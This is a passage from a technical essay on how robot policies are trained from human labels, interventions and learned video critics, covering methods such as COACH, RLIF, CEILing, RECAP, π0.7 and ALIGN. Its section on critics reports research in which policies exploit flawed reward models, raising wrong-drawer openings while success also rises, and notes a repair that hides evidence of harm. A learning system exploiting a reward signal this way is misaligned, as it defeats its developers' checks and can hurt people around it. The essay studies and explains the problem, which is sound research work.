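An engineer who compares success rates will pick the last row. Raising β to protect the person would also slow harmless learning, because the same β controls how freely the robot can improve its grip. Removing the one recording in a hundred that shows the reach across would help more, provided the trained policy then gave that movement zero probability, but somebody would first have to find the recording and mark it as bad.

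## Where the good and bad labels come from

In an afternoon, one person could watch a hundred recordings of the drink being served and find the one where the arm reaches across somebody's lap, but nobody could check the tens of thousands of hours used to train a VLA this way. Developers therefore have to trade the detail of a label against the time it takes to give. Pressing a button after each attempt takes a second but gives a single label to hundreds of movements, while commenting on every movement would take longer than the movements themselves.

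### Success flags and grades

The coarsest label marks a whole attempt as a success or a failure. A simulator can supply it automatically, as can an image classifier like the one in HIL-SERL. In the Q-Planning tests, a person marked each attempt while resetting the scene, which added little work because someone had to be there anyway. This label doesn't identify which movements led to the result, so a value function has to estimate that.

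A success flag also misses any error that the definition of success doesn't cover. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, recorded people with no robotics experience teaching a robot to move a spoon from a holder to a cup. They describe one kind of error in which the person knocks the holder out of place but still gets the spoon into the cup, so a success flag marks the recording as good.

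Grades carry more information than success-or-failure labels. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 (no visible change toward the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). In simulation, the researchers trained models to predict either success or progress from video, then used the predictions as reward. The progress predictions worked nearly as well as the true reward, but the success predictions worked clearly worse. Five grades did as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

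The same grade can still cover different faults. On this scale, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement violated, so it fits both a mug left out of reach and a mug served half empty after a spill. Graders may also change their standards. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who score a learner live reward it for trying at first and later expect results. On longer tasks, similar behaviour received quite different scores, but careless scoring would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that standards changed. In either case, a model trained to predict the raw scores gets contradictory targets.

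### Flagged mistakes and comparisons

Someone who watches a recording can also mark where it went wrong. In a version Yuchen Cui and Scott Niekum proposed in 2018, a teacher divides a recording into stretches and judges each one, so a few marks label many steps. The teacher needs playback software and time to use it. It is also hard to tell where a mistake starts. If a mug tips over at second 12 because of a bad grip at second 4, a teacher who marks only the tipping as bad has labelled the bad grip as good.

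Comparing two recordings is easier than grading either one, because the judge needs no scale. The usual statistical model assumes that each recording has a hidden total reward R, and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

If A's total is 1 higher than B's, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every recording's total changes nothing. If the robot scalds somebody in both recordings, people still pick one, and their answer doesn't show that both were unacceptable. Comparisons are therefore better suited to teaching preferences, such as gentle or quick serving, than prohibitions.

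A teacher can also indicate how to improve an action, for example that the robot should move further left. *CueLearner* (2025) describes this relative feedback as a middle ground. It is more informative than a score but doesn't require the teacher to know the best action.

### Marking single actions between rounds of practice

In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) let users label any available action as good or bad, including actions the learner had not taken. They used the strategy game Wargus rather than a robot. The learner commanded five soldiers against five others, in battles that moved too fast for live feedback or demonstrations. The user scrolled through a recorded battle to add labels, then the learner practised alone, and the cycle repeated.

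Training looks for the policy that maximises

λU − (1 − λ)L

where U is the estimated reward from practice and L is the disagreement with the user's marks. At λ = 1 the learner ignores the user, and at λ = 0 it ignores the practice.

Users mark very few actions, and somebody who marks one action as good hasn't necessarily condemned the rest. Judah and colleagues therefore assume that each situation has a set of equally acceptable actions. A good mark places an action in the set, a bad mark removes it, and an unmarked action has a 50% chance of belonging. The expected probability that the policy picks an acceptable action is then

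½ [1 + π(good) − π(bad)]

where π(good) is the total probability of the actions marked good. L is minus the logarithm of this quantity, summed over the marked situations.

Suppose the drink robot takes the mug by the handle, body or rim with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the user marks only the rim as bad, the expression is 0.45. Any policy that never uses the rim reaches the maximum of 0.5, regardless of how often it uses each of the other grips. If the user also marks the handle as good, the expression becomes 0.75, and only a policy that always uses the handle reaches the new maximum of 1. Marking one action as good therefore counts against the unmarked alternatives, though less than marking them as bad would.

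The best λ varied widely between users, so after each practice session the system tried 11 values, ran the resulting policies and kept the one that earned the most reward. In simulated tests, the researchers replayed marks from four users together with 100 practice battles. Final scores ranged from 88 to 161, and any positive score is a win. Without marks, the scores were −79 on one map and −34 on the other, and rose to only −7 and 12 after 500 battles. More marks did not always lead to a higher score. One user gave 33 marks and got 161, while another gave 115 on the same map and got 93.

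When ten people trained the system live, nine reached a score of 50 with marks alone, but only six did with marks and practice combined. Most gave the combined system only about half as many marks. They had to wait several minutes for each practice session, and the resulting policy sometimes seemed unaffected by their marks, which they found frustrating.

The method for choosing λ lets the system ignore a user's marks when doing so raises the measured reward. This may be sensible in a battle game. But if a robot can serve more drinks by reaching across someone's lap, a user's marking that action as bad could have no effect.

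Teachers also adapt to what they believe a robot is learning, and they can be wrong about it. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, yet people exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to help it.

### Praise depends on how well the learner is doing

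A trainer can also press a button for praise or blame while the robot moves. This yields many labels quickly, but each one arrives late because the trainer needs time to react. If the system assumes the wrong delay, it applies the label to the wrong movement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) allows just over a second, and an earlier system allowed 0.2 seconds.

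It is also unclear what a trainer's button press measures. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. Many such methods assume that feedback depends on the behaviour being taught and not on how well the learner currently performs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) and found it false. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) describes an online study in which people trained a virtual dog over three episodes. They tended to give positive feedback on the first step of the last episode if the dog's behaviour was improving and negative feedback otherwise.

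The advantage has the same property, because it compares an action with the learner's own average. In the earlier example, the robot tightened its loose grip 60% of the time, and tightening had an advantage of +0.2. If training raises the 60% to 95%, the value of the situation becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775, and the advantage of tightening falls to 0.8 − 0.775 = 0.025. Tightening works as well as before, but a trainer who responds to improvement will hardly praise it any more. An algorithm that treats praise as a fixed reward will then lower its estimate of tightening's value and may unlearn the action.

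Fixed rewards can also create loops. Wang gives the example of a trainer who strongly praises each step toward a flag and mildly blames each step away. If praise is worth +2 and blame −1, stepping back and then forward again earns a net +1, so a robot that maximises its total reward can earn more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the flag.

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that uses the feedback directly as the advantage in the policy update. In its simplest form, each press changes only the probability of the action it refers to. Blame makes stepping away less likely and praise makes stepping forward more likely, so the learner gains nothing by pacing. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant converges if the feedback equals the advantage. The proof works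 because the advantage averages to zero under the learner's own policy, so feedback on later actions cancels out in expectation.

Real trainers only approximate this model, and some may well judge every action by a fixed standard. But where the model holds, old labels go out of date. Praise from the first week of training is relative to what the robot did that week, so a dataset that combines it with later praise mixes two scales. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about any training signal that is relative to the learner's current competence.

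### Taking over from the robot

A supervisor who takes the controls supplies a short demonstration and also reveals that something was going wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use both, and they also learn from the times when the supervisor does nothing. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, turns each case into a constraint on the value function. In terms of Q, with B as the threshold for "good enough", the constraints are:

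| What the supervisor does | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Leaves the robot in control | Q(o, robot's action) ≥ B |
| Is about to take over | Q(o, robot's action) < B |
| Is in control | Q(o, supervisor's action) ≥ Q(o, any other action) |

Training adjusts the estimate of Q to fit the constraints collected so far. The robot then drives again, and the supervisor's new decisions add more constraints. In real and simulated driving, the method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute, not counting the time the expert spent watching. The first constraint depends on the supervisor paying attention, because failing to intervene counts as approval even when the supervisor is looking away.

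*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the supervisor's corrections are close to the best available, because it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a crash has noticed the danger, but a car that copies the braking has not learned to avoid the situation. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic spreads the penalty back to the earlier actions that led to the intervention.

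In simulation, a computer program acted as the supervisor. It usually took over when a separate value function rated the program's action as clearly better than the robot's, so it could choose good times to intervene even if it controlled the robot poorly. The table gives the results for the weakest supervisors, on a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference policy. HG-DAgger is a form of DAgger that copies the supervisor's corrections.

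| Task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random interventions | RLIF, value-based interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in the hand | about 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

The timing of interventions carries information, but it can't explain everything, because the hopper reached 75 even when interventions came at random. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

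*RLIF* helps explain its results with a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. Apart from an error term, the gap is no larger than the supervisor's shortfall as an operator or the shortfall of the standard they judge by, whichever is smaller. The corresponding bound for DAgger includes only the supervisor's shortfall as an operator. If the best policy scores 100, the supervisor scores 40 as an operator and their standard scores 95, the bound is 5 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger, plus the error term. RLIF loses this advantage if the supervisor judges poorly, and in the tests a less accurate value function led to worse policies.

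An intervention gets the same label, −1, whether the supervisor saw a danger, lost patience or wanted the robot to stop blocking a doorway. A robot can also get the maximum total reward of 0 by standing still, unless the supervisor takes over when nothing happens. HIL-SERL avoids this by using interventions alongside a reward for success.

### Corrections and evaluations together

Some supervisors see a mistake but can't correct it. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, address this with CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), which starts from ten demonstrations and gives the teacher a remote control and a switch. Every step begins with a label q = 1. If the teacher corrects the movement, the corrected step gets a larger label, α. If the movement is bad and hard to correct, the teacher flips the switch and the following steps get 0 until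 the teacher flips it back. Training then minimises

−q log π(a | o)

which is behaviour cloning with a weight on each step. The value of α is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. If the teacher corrects one step in five, α is 4, and the two groups have the same total weight when no step has a label of 0.

Ten people took part in a comparison on four simulated tasks, such as unplugging a charger. The averages over the tasks were:

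| Method | Steps it learns from | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10 demonstrations | 38% |
| Evaluation only | Robot steps marked good | 49% |
| Cloning | 100 demonstrations | 75% |
| HG-DAgger | Corrected steps | 74% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Corrected steps and all other robot steps | 87% |
| CEILing | Corrected steps and robot steps marked good | 94% |

All the interactive methods also started from the ten demonstrations. Evaluation alone helped little, which Chisari and colleagues attribute partly to small errors in the timing of the switch. Corrections made the largest difference. The switch added about 7 points to the best method without it, though each number comes from only three training runs per task. On a real arm, CEILing reached 83% to 95% on four tasks after about an hour of training or less.

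The algorithm ignores steps labeled 0. This doesn't teach the policy to avoid the actions in those steps, so if a demonstration contains the same mistake, the policy will still learn to copy it.

### Critics that learn from video

All these methods need a person to watch the robot. A learned critic is a model that replaces that person by scoring how well camera images match an instruction. Training it takes a lot of resources, but it can then label any number of recordings.

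Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a critic, VLAC, on more than 3,000 hours of human activity and about 1,200 hours of robot data. Nobody had to grade these recordings. The training assumes that every recording shows an efficient success, so that elapsed time can stand in for progress:

progress from frame i to frame j = (j − i) / (T − i)

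In a recording of T = 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 counts as progress of 40/80, or half of the remaining task. Going from frame 60 back to frame 20 counts as negative progress. To teach the critic about failure, the team set progress to 0 for nearly identical frames and for some recordings paired with the wrong instruction.

Under this definition, a detour also counts as progress. If a demonstrator swings the mug past someone's face on the way to the table, the swing counts as much as any other movement of the same length.

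Zhai and colleagues tested whether the critic's scores put the frames of unfamiliar recordings in the right order, with 1 meaning perfect order. Given one reference recording, VLAC scored 0.89 on successful attempts and 0.44 on failed ones, so its output did reflect failure. Using VLAC as the reward on a real arm raised success on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, although each evaluation had only 10 trials.

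Shared robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created some for *RoboReward* by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. These artificial failures reduced the average error of the smaller of their two models from 1.45 to 0.85 points on a five-point scale. The larger model had an error of 0.67, the lowest of 22 models available around the end of 2025 and just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69.

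They also compared it with a human judge on a real arm, with 20 trials per result.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the models' accuracy, and in simulation more accurate critics also led to better policies. Accuracy on a fixed set of recordings therefore seems a good way to choose a critic, although the recordings a policy produces change as it trains.

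### How a policy exploits a critic

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that a critic overrates. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as critics mainly by giving high scores to policies that had not solved the task. All the models it examined tended to misjudge objects that were partly out of view, give credit for mere closeness to the goal and miss brief events, so they could miss a splash of hot tea.

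*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, shows that the damage can be hard to see. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. At first, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The researchers then trained it with different rewards, including Robometer, another critic published in 2026.

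| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong drawers |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that all three rewards worked. Robometer had also passed a standard accuracy check, scoring a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. Such cases made up only about a sixth of the failures, so they barely affected the overall figure.

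The exponential formula from the previous section explains why successes and wrong drawers both become more common. Suppose a critic scores successes 0.65, wrong drawers 0.6 and all other failures 0.2, and β is 0.5. If these outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69%, multiplying each share by exp(score / β) and rescaling gives 29%, 22% and 49%. Although the critic correctly ranks success highest, wrong drawers also become more common because they score far above the other failures.

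This also makes the problem predictable. Before training a robot to stack cubes, *CriticHack* used the starting policy's attempts to predict which of three arrangements Robometer would get wrong. Training then raised the share of stacks with the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two. The drawer result held on a physical arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's reward.

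Their repair scores each attempt on altered images that show every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place. The upper drawer, which starts partly open, then looks untouched, so opening it further earns no credit. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points, while openings of the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9. The training took place in simulation, where putting an object back is easy. The repair also makes harmful conduct harder to detect, because it removes evidence of harm along with undeserved credit. If the drink robot knocks over a vase while serving, the altered images show the vase standing.

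### Screening demonstrations automatically

Demonstrations need labels too, especially if people are going to teach their own robots at home. Sojib and Begum collected 1,200 demonstrations, mostly from 15 lay users, and mixed some of the faulty ones into sets of good ones. When 20% of a set came from users who had failed the task, a cloned policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% at closing a drawer and from 100% to 20% at picking up a spoon.

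Their method, BED (Behavior Cloning for Error Detection), looks for recordings that don't fit with the rest. It gives each recording i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and trains a policy and the weights together to minimise

Σ wᵢ × (policy's average squared error on recording i) + k (mN − Σ wᵢ)²

where N is the number of recordings, m is the share assumed to be good and k sets the strength of the second term. Giving a low weight to a recording that the policy can't fit reduces the first term. The second term stops the weights from all going to zero. The full version also penalises recordings that follow an unusual path.

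Across five tasks, BED flagged as bad 96 of 104 recordings in which the user struggled but finished, and 89 of 104 in which the user failed. It flagged only 77 of 104 recordings of deliberate errors, such as throwing the spoon onto the table. These recordings resembled good ones for most of their length. After BED removed the recordings it had flagged from the sets with failed attempts, success at both the drawer and the spoon task returned to 100%.

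The test was easier than a real home would be. For four of the five tasks, one expert, the paper's first author, made all the good recordings. BED may therefore have been separating the expert's style from everyone else's, rather than good teaching by non-experts from bad.

The method also assumes that most recordings are correct and that correct recordings resemble each other. A recovery from a crooked grip is unusual, so BED might discard it, although such recordings help a policy recover from its own errors. If one recording in a hundred showed a reach across the lap, BED would probably discard it. If eighty did, BED would be more likely to discard the twenty that went around.

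## Filtering, weighting and conditioning on the labels

BED deletes the recordings it flags and trains the policy to imitate the rest, which is the simplest way to use the labels. A developer can instead keep every recording and either give the better actions more weight or feed the label to the policy as an extra input. All three methods are still behaviour cloning, so they work on a fixed set of recordings and are easy to apply to a large VLA.

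### Three ways to copy selectively

Filtering and weighting both put a weight on each recorded step in the cloning objective, as CEILing does:

Σ wₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Filtering gives a step a weight of 1 if its label is good and 0 if it is bad. Advantage-weighted regression, which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses

wₜ = exp(A(oₜ, aₜ) / β)

This weight is the exponential from the closed-form solution for the best policy near a reference. The recordings contain each action about as often as the reference policy takes it, so cloning them with these weights moves the network toward that solution without requiring Z(o).

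The choice of β determines how much of the data has a real effect on training. Suppose that out of 1,000 recorded steps, 100 have an advantage of +1, 800 have 0 and 100 have −1. At β = 1 the weights are 2.7, 1 and 0.37, and the 100 best steps carry 25% of the total weight. At β = 0.25 the weights are 55, 1 and 0.02, and the same 100 steps carry 87%. Weighting with a small β is therefore close to filtering, and Amin and colleagues object to it because it makes little use of most of the data. The weights are also always positive, so training still pushes the policy slightly toward copying even the worst recorded action.

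Conditioning leaves all the weights at 1 and changes the input instead:

Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, labelₜ)

When the robot runs, the developer sets the label to "good". In an invented example, 100 recordings show the drink robot gripping the mug in the same situation, and somebody has labelled each grip. The last three columns show how a policy that fits the data perfectly behaves.

| Grip | Recordings | Labelled good | Cloned without labels | Asked for "good" | Asked for "bad" |
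|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 60 | 30 | 60% | 53% | 70% |
| Body | 30 | 27 | 30% | 47% | 7% |
| Rim | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 23% |

A policy trained only on the 57 good recordings would also choose the handle 53% of the time and the body 47%, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit, filtering and conditioning lead to the same behaviour. Any benefit of conditioning must come from what else the network learns from the bad recordings, such as what a mug looks like from an odd angle or how the gripper responds to a command. Amin and colleagues make a version of this argument, that models generalise best when they train on a lot of data. The drawback of conditioning is shown in the last column, which has no equivalent for a filtered policy.

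### How mixed demonstrations affect plain cloning

How much these methods help depends on how much bad demonstrations harm a policy trained without labels. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured this harm using the robomimic datasets. For each task, six people recorded 50 demonstrations each by remote control. Two of them were experienced ("better"), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). Each demonstration takes the label of the person who recorded it, so the labels are coarse but require almost no effort to collect.

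The table compares plain cloning with a recurrent policy, whose network keeps a memory of recent observations, on two simulated tasks. In one, the robot moves a can between bins, and in the other, it fits a square nut over a rod.

| Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, recurrent | Nut, plain | Nut, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 okay | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
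| 100 better | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| 100 worse + 100 better | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |
| All 300 | 86% | 100% | 53% | 78% |

On the nut task, adding the worse operators to the better ones lowered plain cloning from 59% to 47%, so a developer who uses plain cloning should filter them out. The same addition raised the recurrent policy from 66% to 73%, so filtering would have hurt it. Mandlekar and colleagues did not test why. One possible explanation is that the last few movements show whether a careful or a clumsy operator is in control, so the network can use them in place of a written label.

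They also tried offline reinforcement learning, which should have had an advantage because it received a reward for each completed task. On the nut task with the better operators, two standard algorithms reached only 32% and 1%. Even on a dataset that paired a success with a failure from each starting position, the same two algorithms reached only 45% and 6%, while plain cloning, which ignores the reward, reached 64%. The stronger of the two did beat cloning on recordings made by reinforcement-learning agents, by 91% to 65% at lifting a cube. So in 2021, the available algorithms could not make good use of labels on human data.

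### How RECAP labels an action

Amin and colleagues trained π*0.6 with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which labels every movement by its advantage, then conditions the VLA on that label. They released the method in November 2025 and presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

A person first marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for the final step of a success and a large penalty for the final step of a failure. A quick success therefore gives the highest total, and any success beats a failure if the penalty is large enough. In an attempt that is going well, the value of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left. A network with 670 million parameters learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction. It outputs a probability for each of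 201 ranges of value, and the estimate is the average value weighted by these probabilities.

The advantage of a short stretch of movement is then the rewards during it plus the change in value. Suppose the value function estimates that 60 steps remain, and the robot takes 10 of them. If the value function then estimates that 40 remain, the advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = +10, because the robot has saved 10 steps compared with the first estimate. If it estimates that 55 remain, the advantage is −10 − 55 + 60 = −5. With a threshold of 0, the first stretch gets the label "positive" and the second "negative". In task-specific training, each stretch is 50 steps long, or one second.

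These numbers could describe the drink robot arriving at the person's chair. Reaching across the lap leaves 40 steps to go, and carrying the mug around the chair leaves 55. If the robot reaches across in a third of the recordings, the average is 60 steps in total, which matches the estimate. If people count both routes as successes, RECAP labels the reach across the lap as positive and the route around the chair as negative. To prevent this, whoever marks the attempts has to count a reach across the lap as a failure. The value function could then learn to predict the penalty when an observation shows the mug over somebody's legs.

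In practice, the threshold is seldom 0. Amin and colleagues set it separately for each task, so that about 30% of the demonstrations in pre-training and about 40% of the rollouts in later training count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where training on good demonstrations had produced reliable but slow policies, they labelled only about 10% as positive. "Positive" therefore means that an action is among the best in its dataset, rather than merely acceptable. Even if 95% of the movements in a dataset are fine, most of the fine ones can be labelled "negative".

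The VLA receives the label as ordinary text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", placed after the instruction and before the actions. This text is left out 30% of the time during training, so the same network also learns to act without a label. When the robot is operating, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, marking them all as positive without consulting the value function. This assumes that the expert always corrects the robot well. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the task, and that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. If a hurried supervisor grabs the mug by the rim, the policy learns that grip as good behaviour. But the rule also lets the labels reflect conduct. If the supervisor takes over and steers the mug around the chair, that movement counts as positive even though it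 is slow. The robot's own movements before the takeover keep their labels from the value function.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on real robots with two arms, and gave each task a time limit:

- folding a T-shirt or a pair of shorts within 200 seconds
- folding varied laundry within 500 seconds, measured on a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items
- making a double espresso within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as a spill
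- folding, labelling and stacking a cardboard box within 600 seconds

Their main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour, which combines speed and reliability. Adding data from the robot's own practice more than doubled throughput on the varied laundry and the espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on everything except the varied laundry. On the T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised throughput by 50%. On the boxes, each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but reached about twice its starting level after the second.

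On the T-shirts and shorts task, RECAP had by far the highest throughput of three methods trained on the same data. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, was stable only with a very tight limit and then improved little. The comparison favours RECAP in one respect, because it started from a model already trained with advantage labels, while the other two methods started from a model trained by plain cloning. Part of the gap may therefore come from this earlier training rather than from the choice between weighting and conditioning.

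A separate experiment aimed to remove one fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing upward, and each attempt began with the shirt laid out in a way that often made the existing policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

This is encouraging for conduct, because it suggests that RECAP can nearly eliminate any fault that people can see and always mark as a failure. However, a collar that faces the wrong way 3% of the time is only a small nuisance, and nobody gets hurt while the robot practises. To learn in the same way not to reach across people's laps, a robot would need 1,200 attempts with a dummy in the chair, and it might still reach across someone occasionally.

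### Separate labels for speed, quality and mistakes

RECAP combines speed and success in a single label, but Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) separates them. Its VLA receives up to three labels in its text input. Speed is the length of the whole recording in steps, rounded to the nearest 500. Quality is a grade from 1 to 5. A mistake flag marks individual segments in which the robot did something wrong, such as missing a grasp. The speed label is calculated from the recording, while people supply the other two.

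A typical input for peeling vegetables includes "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." Training omits all three labels 15% of the time and sometimes omits just one, so the policy can also run with only some of them. When running the robot, Ai and colleagues always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. They set the speed label to a length that only 15% of the recordings of that task are shorter than.

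These labels let them train on data that developers usually throw away, including failed demonstrations and rollouts from older models. One general-purpose π0.7 model matched the separate models trained with RECAP for espresso, boxes and laundry, and had higher throughput on the boxes and the varied laundry. π0.7 had no reinforcement learning of its own on those tasks, but some of its training data came from π*0.6 while that model was practising with reward. Conditioning on the labels therefore let one model learn skills that other models had acquired through reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues removed either the robots' own rollouts or the labels, performance fell on all of these tasks.

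In their most useful experiment for choosing between filtering and conditioning, they graded human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality, then made four datasets from the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all the demonstrations. For each dataset, they trained one model with the labels and one without. Average quality fell as the datasets grew. The models with labels still kept improving up to the full dataset, while those without labels could get worse with more data, as plain cloning did in robomimic.

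The unlabelled model trained on the best 30% is an ordinary filtered policy, so this result suggests that filtering is sensible when the policy doesn't take the labels as input, but discards useful data when it does. The result comes from one task, with one model for each combination, and people graded the demonstrations. Less reliable labels might not produce the same pattern.

Separate labels also let users make requests that they can't make with RECAP's single label. A policy like π0.7 has separate inputs for quality and speed, so someone serving a hot drink could ask for high quality at low speed, as they probably would want. Ai and colleagues asked for fast work in all their tests, so they did not check whether asking for slower work makes the robot gentler.

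### Does the policy respond to its label?

A correct label can still have little effect. In a VLA, the text goes through a large language network before it reaches the part that generates movement, and two words about the advantage may hardly change that movement. In *ALIGN*, a paper for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, Wang, Qiu and colleagues tried to improve both the accuracy of the labels and the policy's response to them.

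The labels come from a classifier trained on pairs of frames from clean demonstrations. A pair counts as positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first. To label a step in a messier recording, the classifier compares the current frame with the one 50 frames earlier and predicts whether the robot has made progress. The classifier outputs the label directly, whereas RECAP subtracts one estimated value from another, so errors in the two estimates can flip a label near the threshold. Like VLAC, the classifier learns to treat elapsed time in a demonstration as progress, so it can count a harmful movement as progress.

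To strengthen the response, ALIGN feeds the label into every layer of the network that generates movement. The training data for each task were 100 clean demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately failed, retried and then succeeded. Each result below comes from 30 attempts on a real robot.

| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, clean demonstrations only | 47% | 7% |
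| Cloning, all demonstrations | 50% | 3% |
| RECAP-style labels as text | 50% | 27% |
| Classifier's labels as text | 70% | 40% |
| Classifier's labels in every layer (ALIGN) | 90% | 57% |

Both changes seem to help, but 30 attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. On the bowls, the 95% interval is 74% to 97% for ALIGN and 52% to 83% for the same labels as text.

The RECAP-style row may also understate what RECAP can do. Wang and colleagues marked the top 70% of steps as positive. Amin and colleagues give 30% to 40% for most stages in their appendix, although their main text mentions the 30th percentile, which would mean 70%. Any fixed quota also fits this data badly, because the operators' deliberate errors took up only a small part of each recording. If nearly all frames are good, a rule that marks 70% of frames as positive can't include many more than 70% of the good ones. On the bowl task,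 the RECAP-style labels marked 71% of the good frames as positive and the classifier marked 79%, so the quota may explain much of the difference.

Wang and colleagues measured how the policy responded to the label by changing only the label, with the camera images and random noise held fixed, and checking how consistently the predicted movement changed. Across six ways of feeding in the label, a more consistent change went with a higher success rate on both tasks. When the labels were given as text, three or four levels of progress worked no better than two on the bowls and clearly worse on the key. This does not contradict the use of five quality grades in π0.7, because those grades contain new information from people, while ALIGN's extra levels only divide the same estimate of progress more finely.

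They also compared filtering with conditioning, using the same classifier for both. A third robot had to grasp a wardrobe handle and open the door, and each policy got 50 attempts. Cloning all the demonstrations led to 34% success. Dropping the frames that the classifier had labelled as bad, only 5.7% of the data, raised this to 76%, and conditioning with ALIGN reached 86%. ALIGN's further gain amounts to 5 attempts out of 50, which could be chance, though its successful attempts were also faster, averaging 43 seconds compared with 51. In this test, most of the benefit came from identifying the bad frames, and much less from the choice between filtering and conditioning.

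### When a useful movement gets a bad label

In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (July 2026), Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues tried RECAP under harder conditions and with far less data. Their humanoid robot restocks bags of chips in a replica supermarket. It takes a bag from a box, turns at the waist, puts the bag on a shelf and turns back for the next one. They started from a publicly available VLA and 81 demonstrations, about 52 minutes of work, then ran two rounds of RECAP with 116 rollouts in total.

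| Policy | Success in 50 attempts | Mean time for a success | Most bags in a row without a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 32% | 24.3 s | 4 |
| After one round | 42% | 22.4 s | 1 |
| After two rounds | 22% | 21.1 s | 1 |

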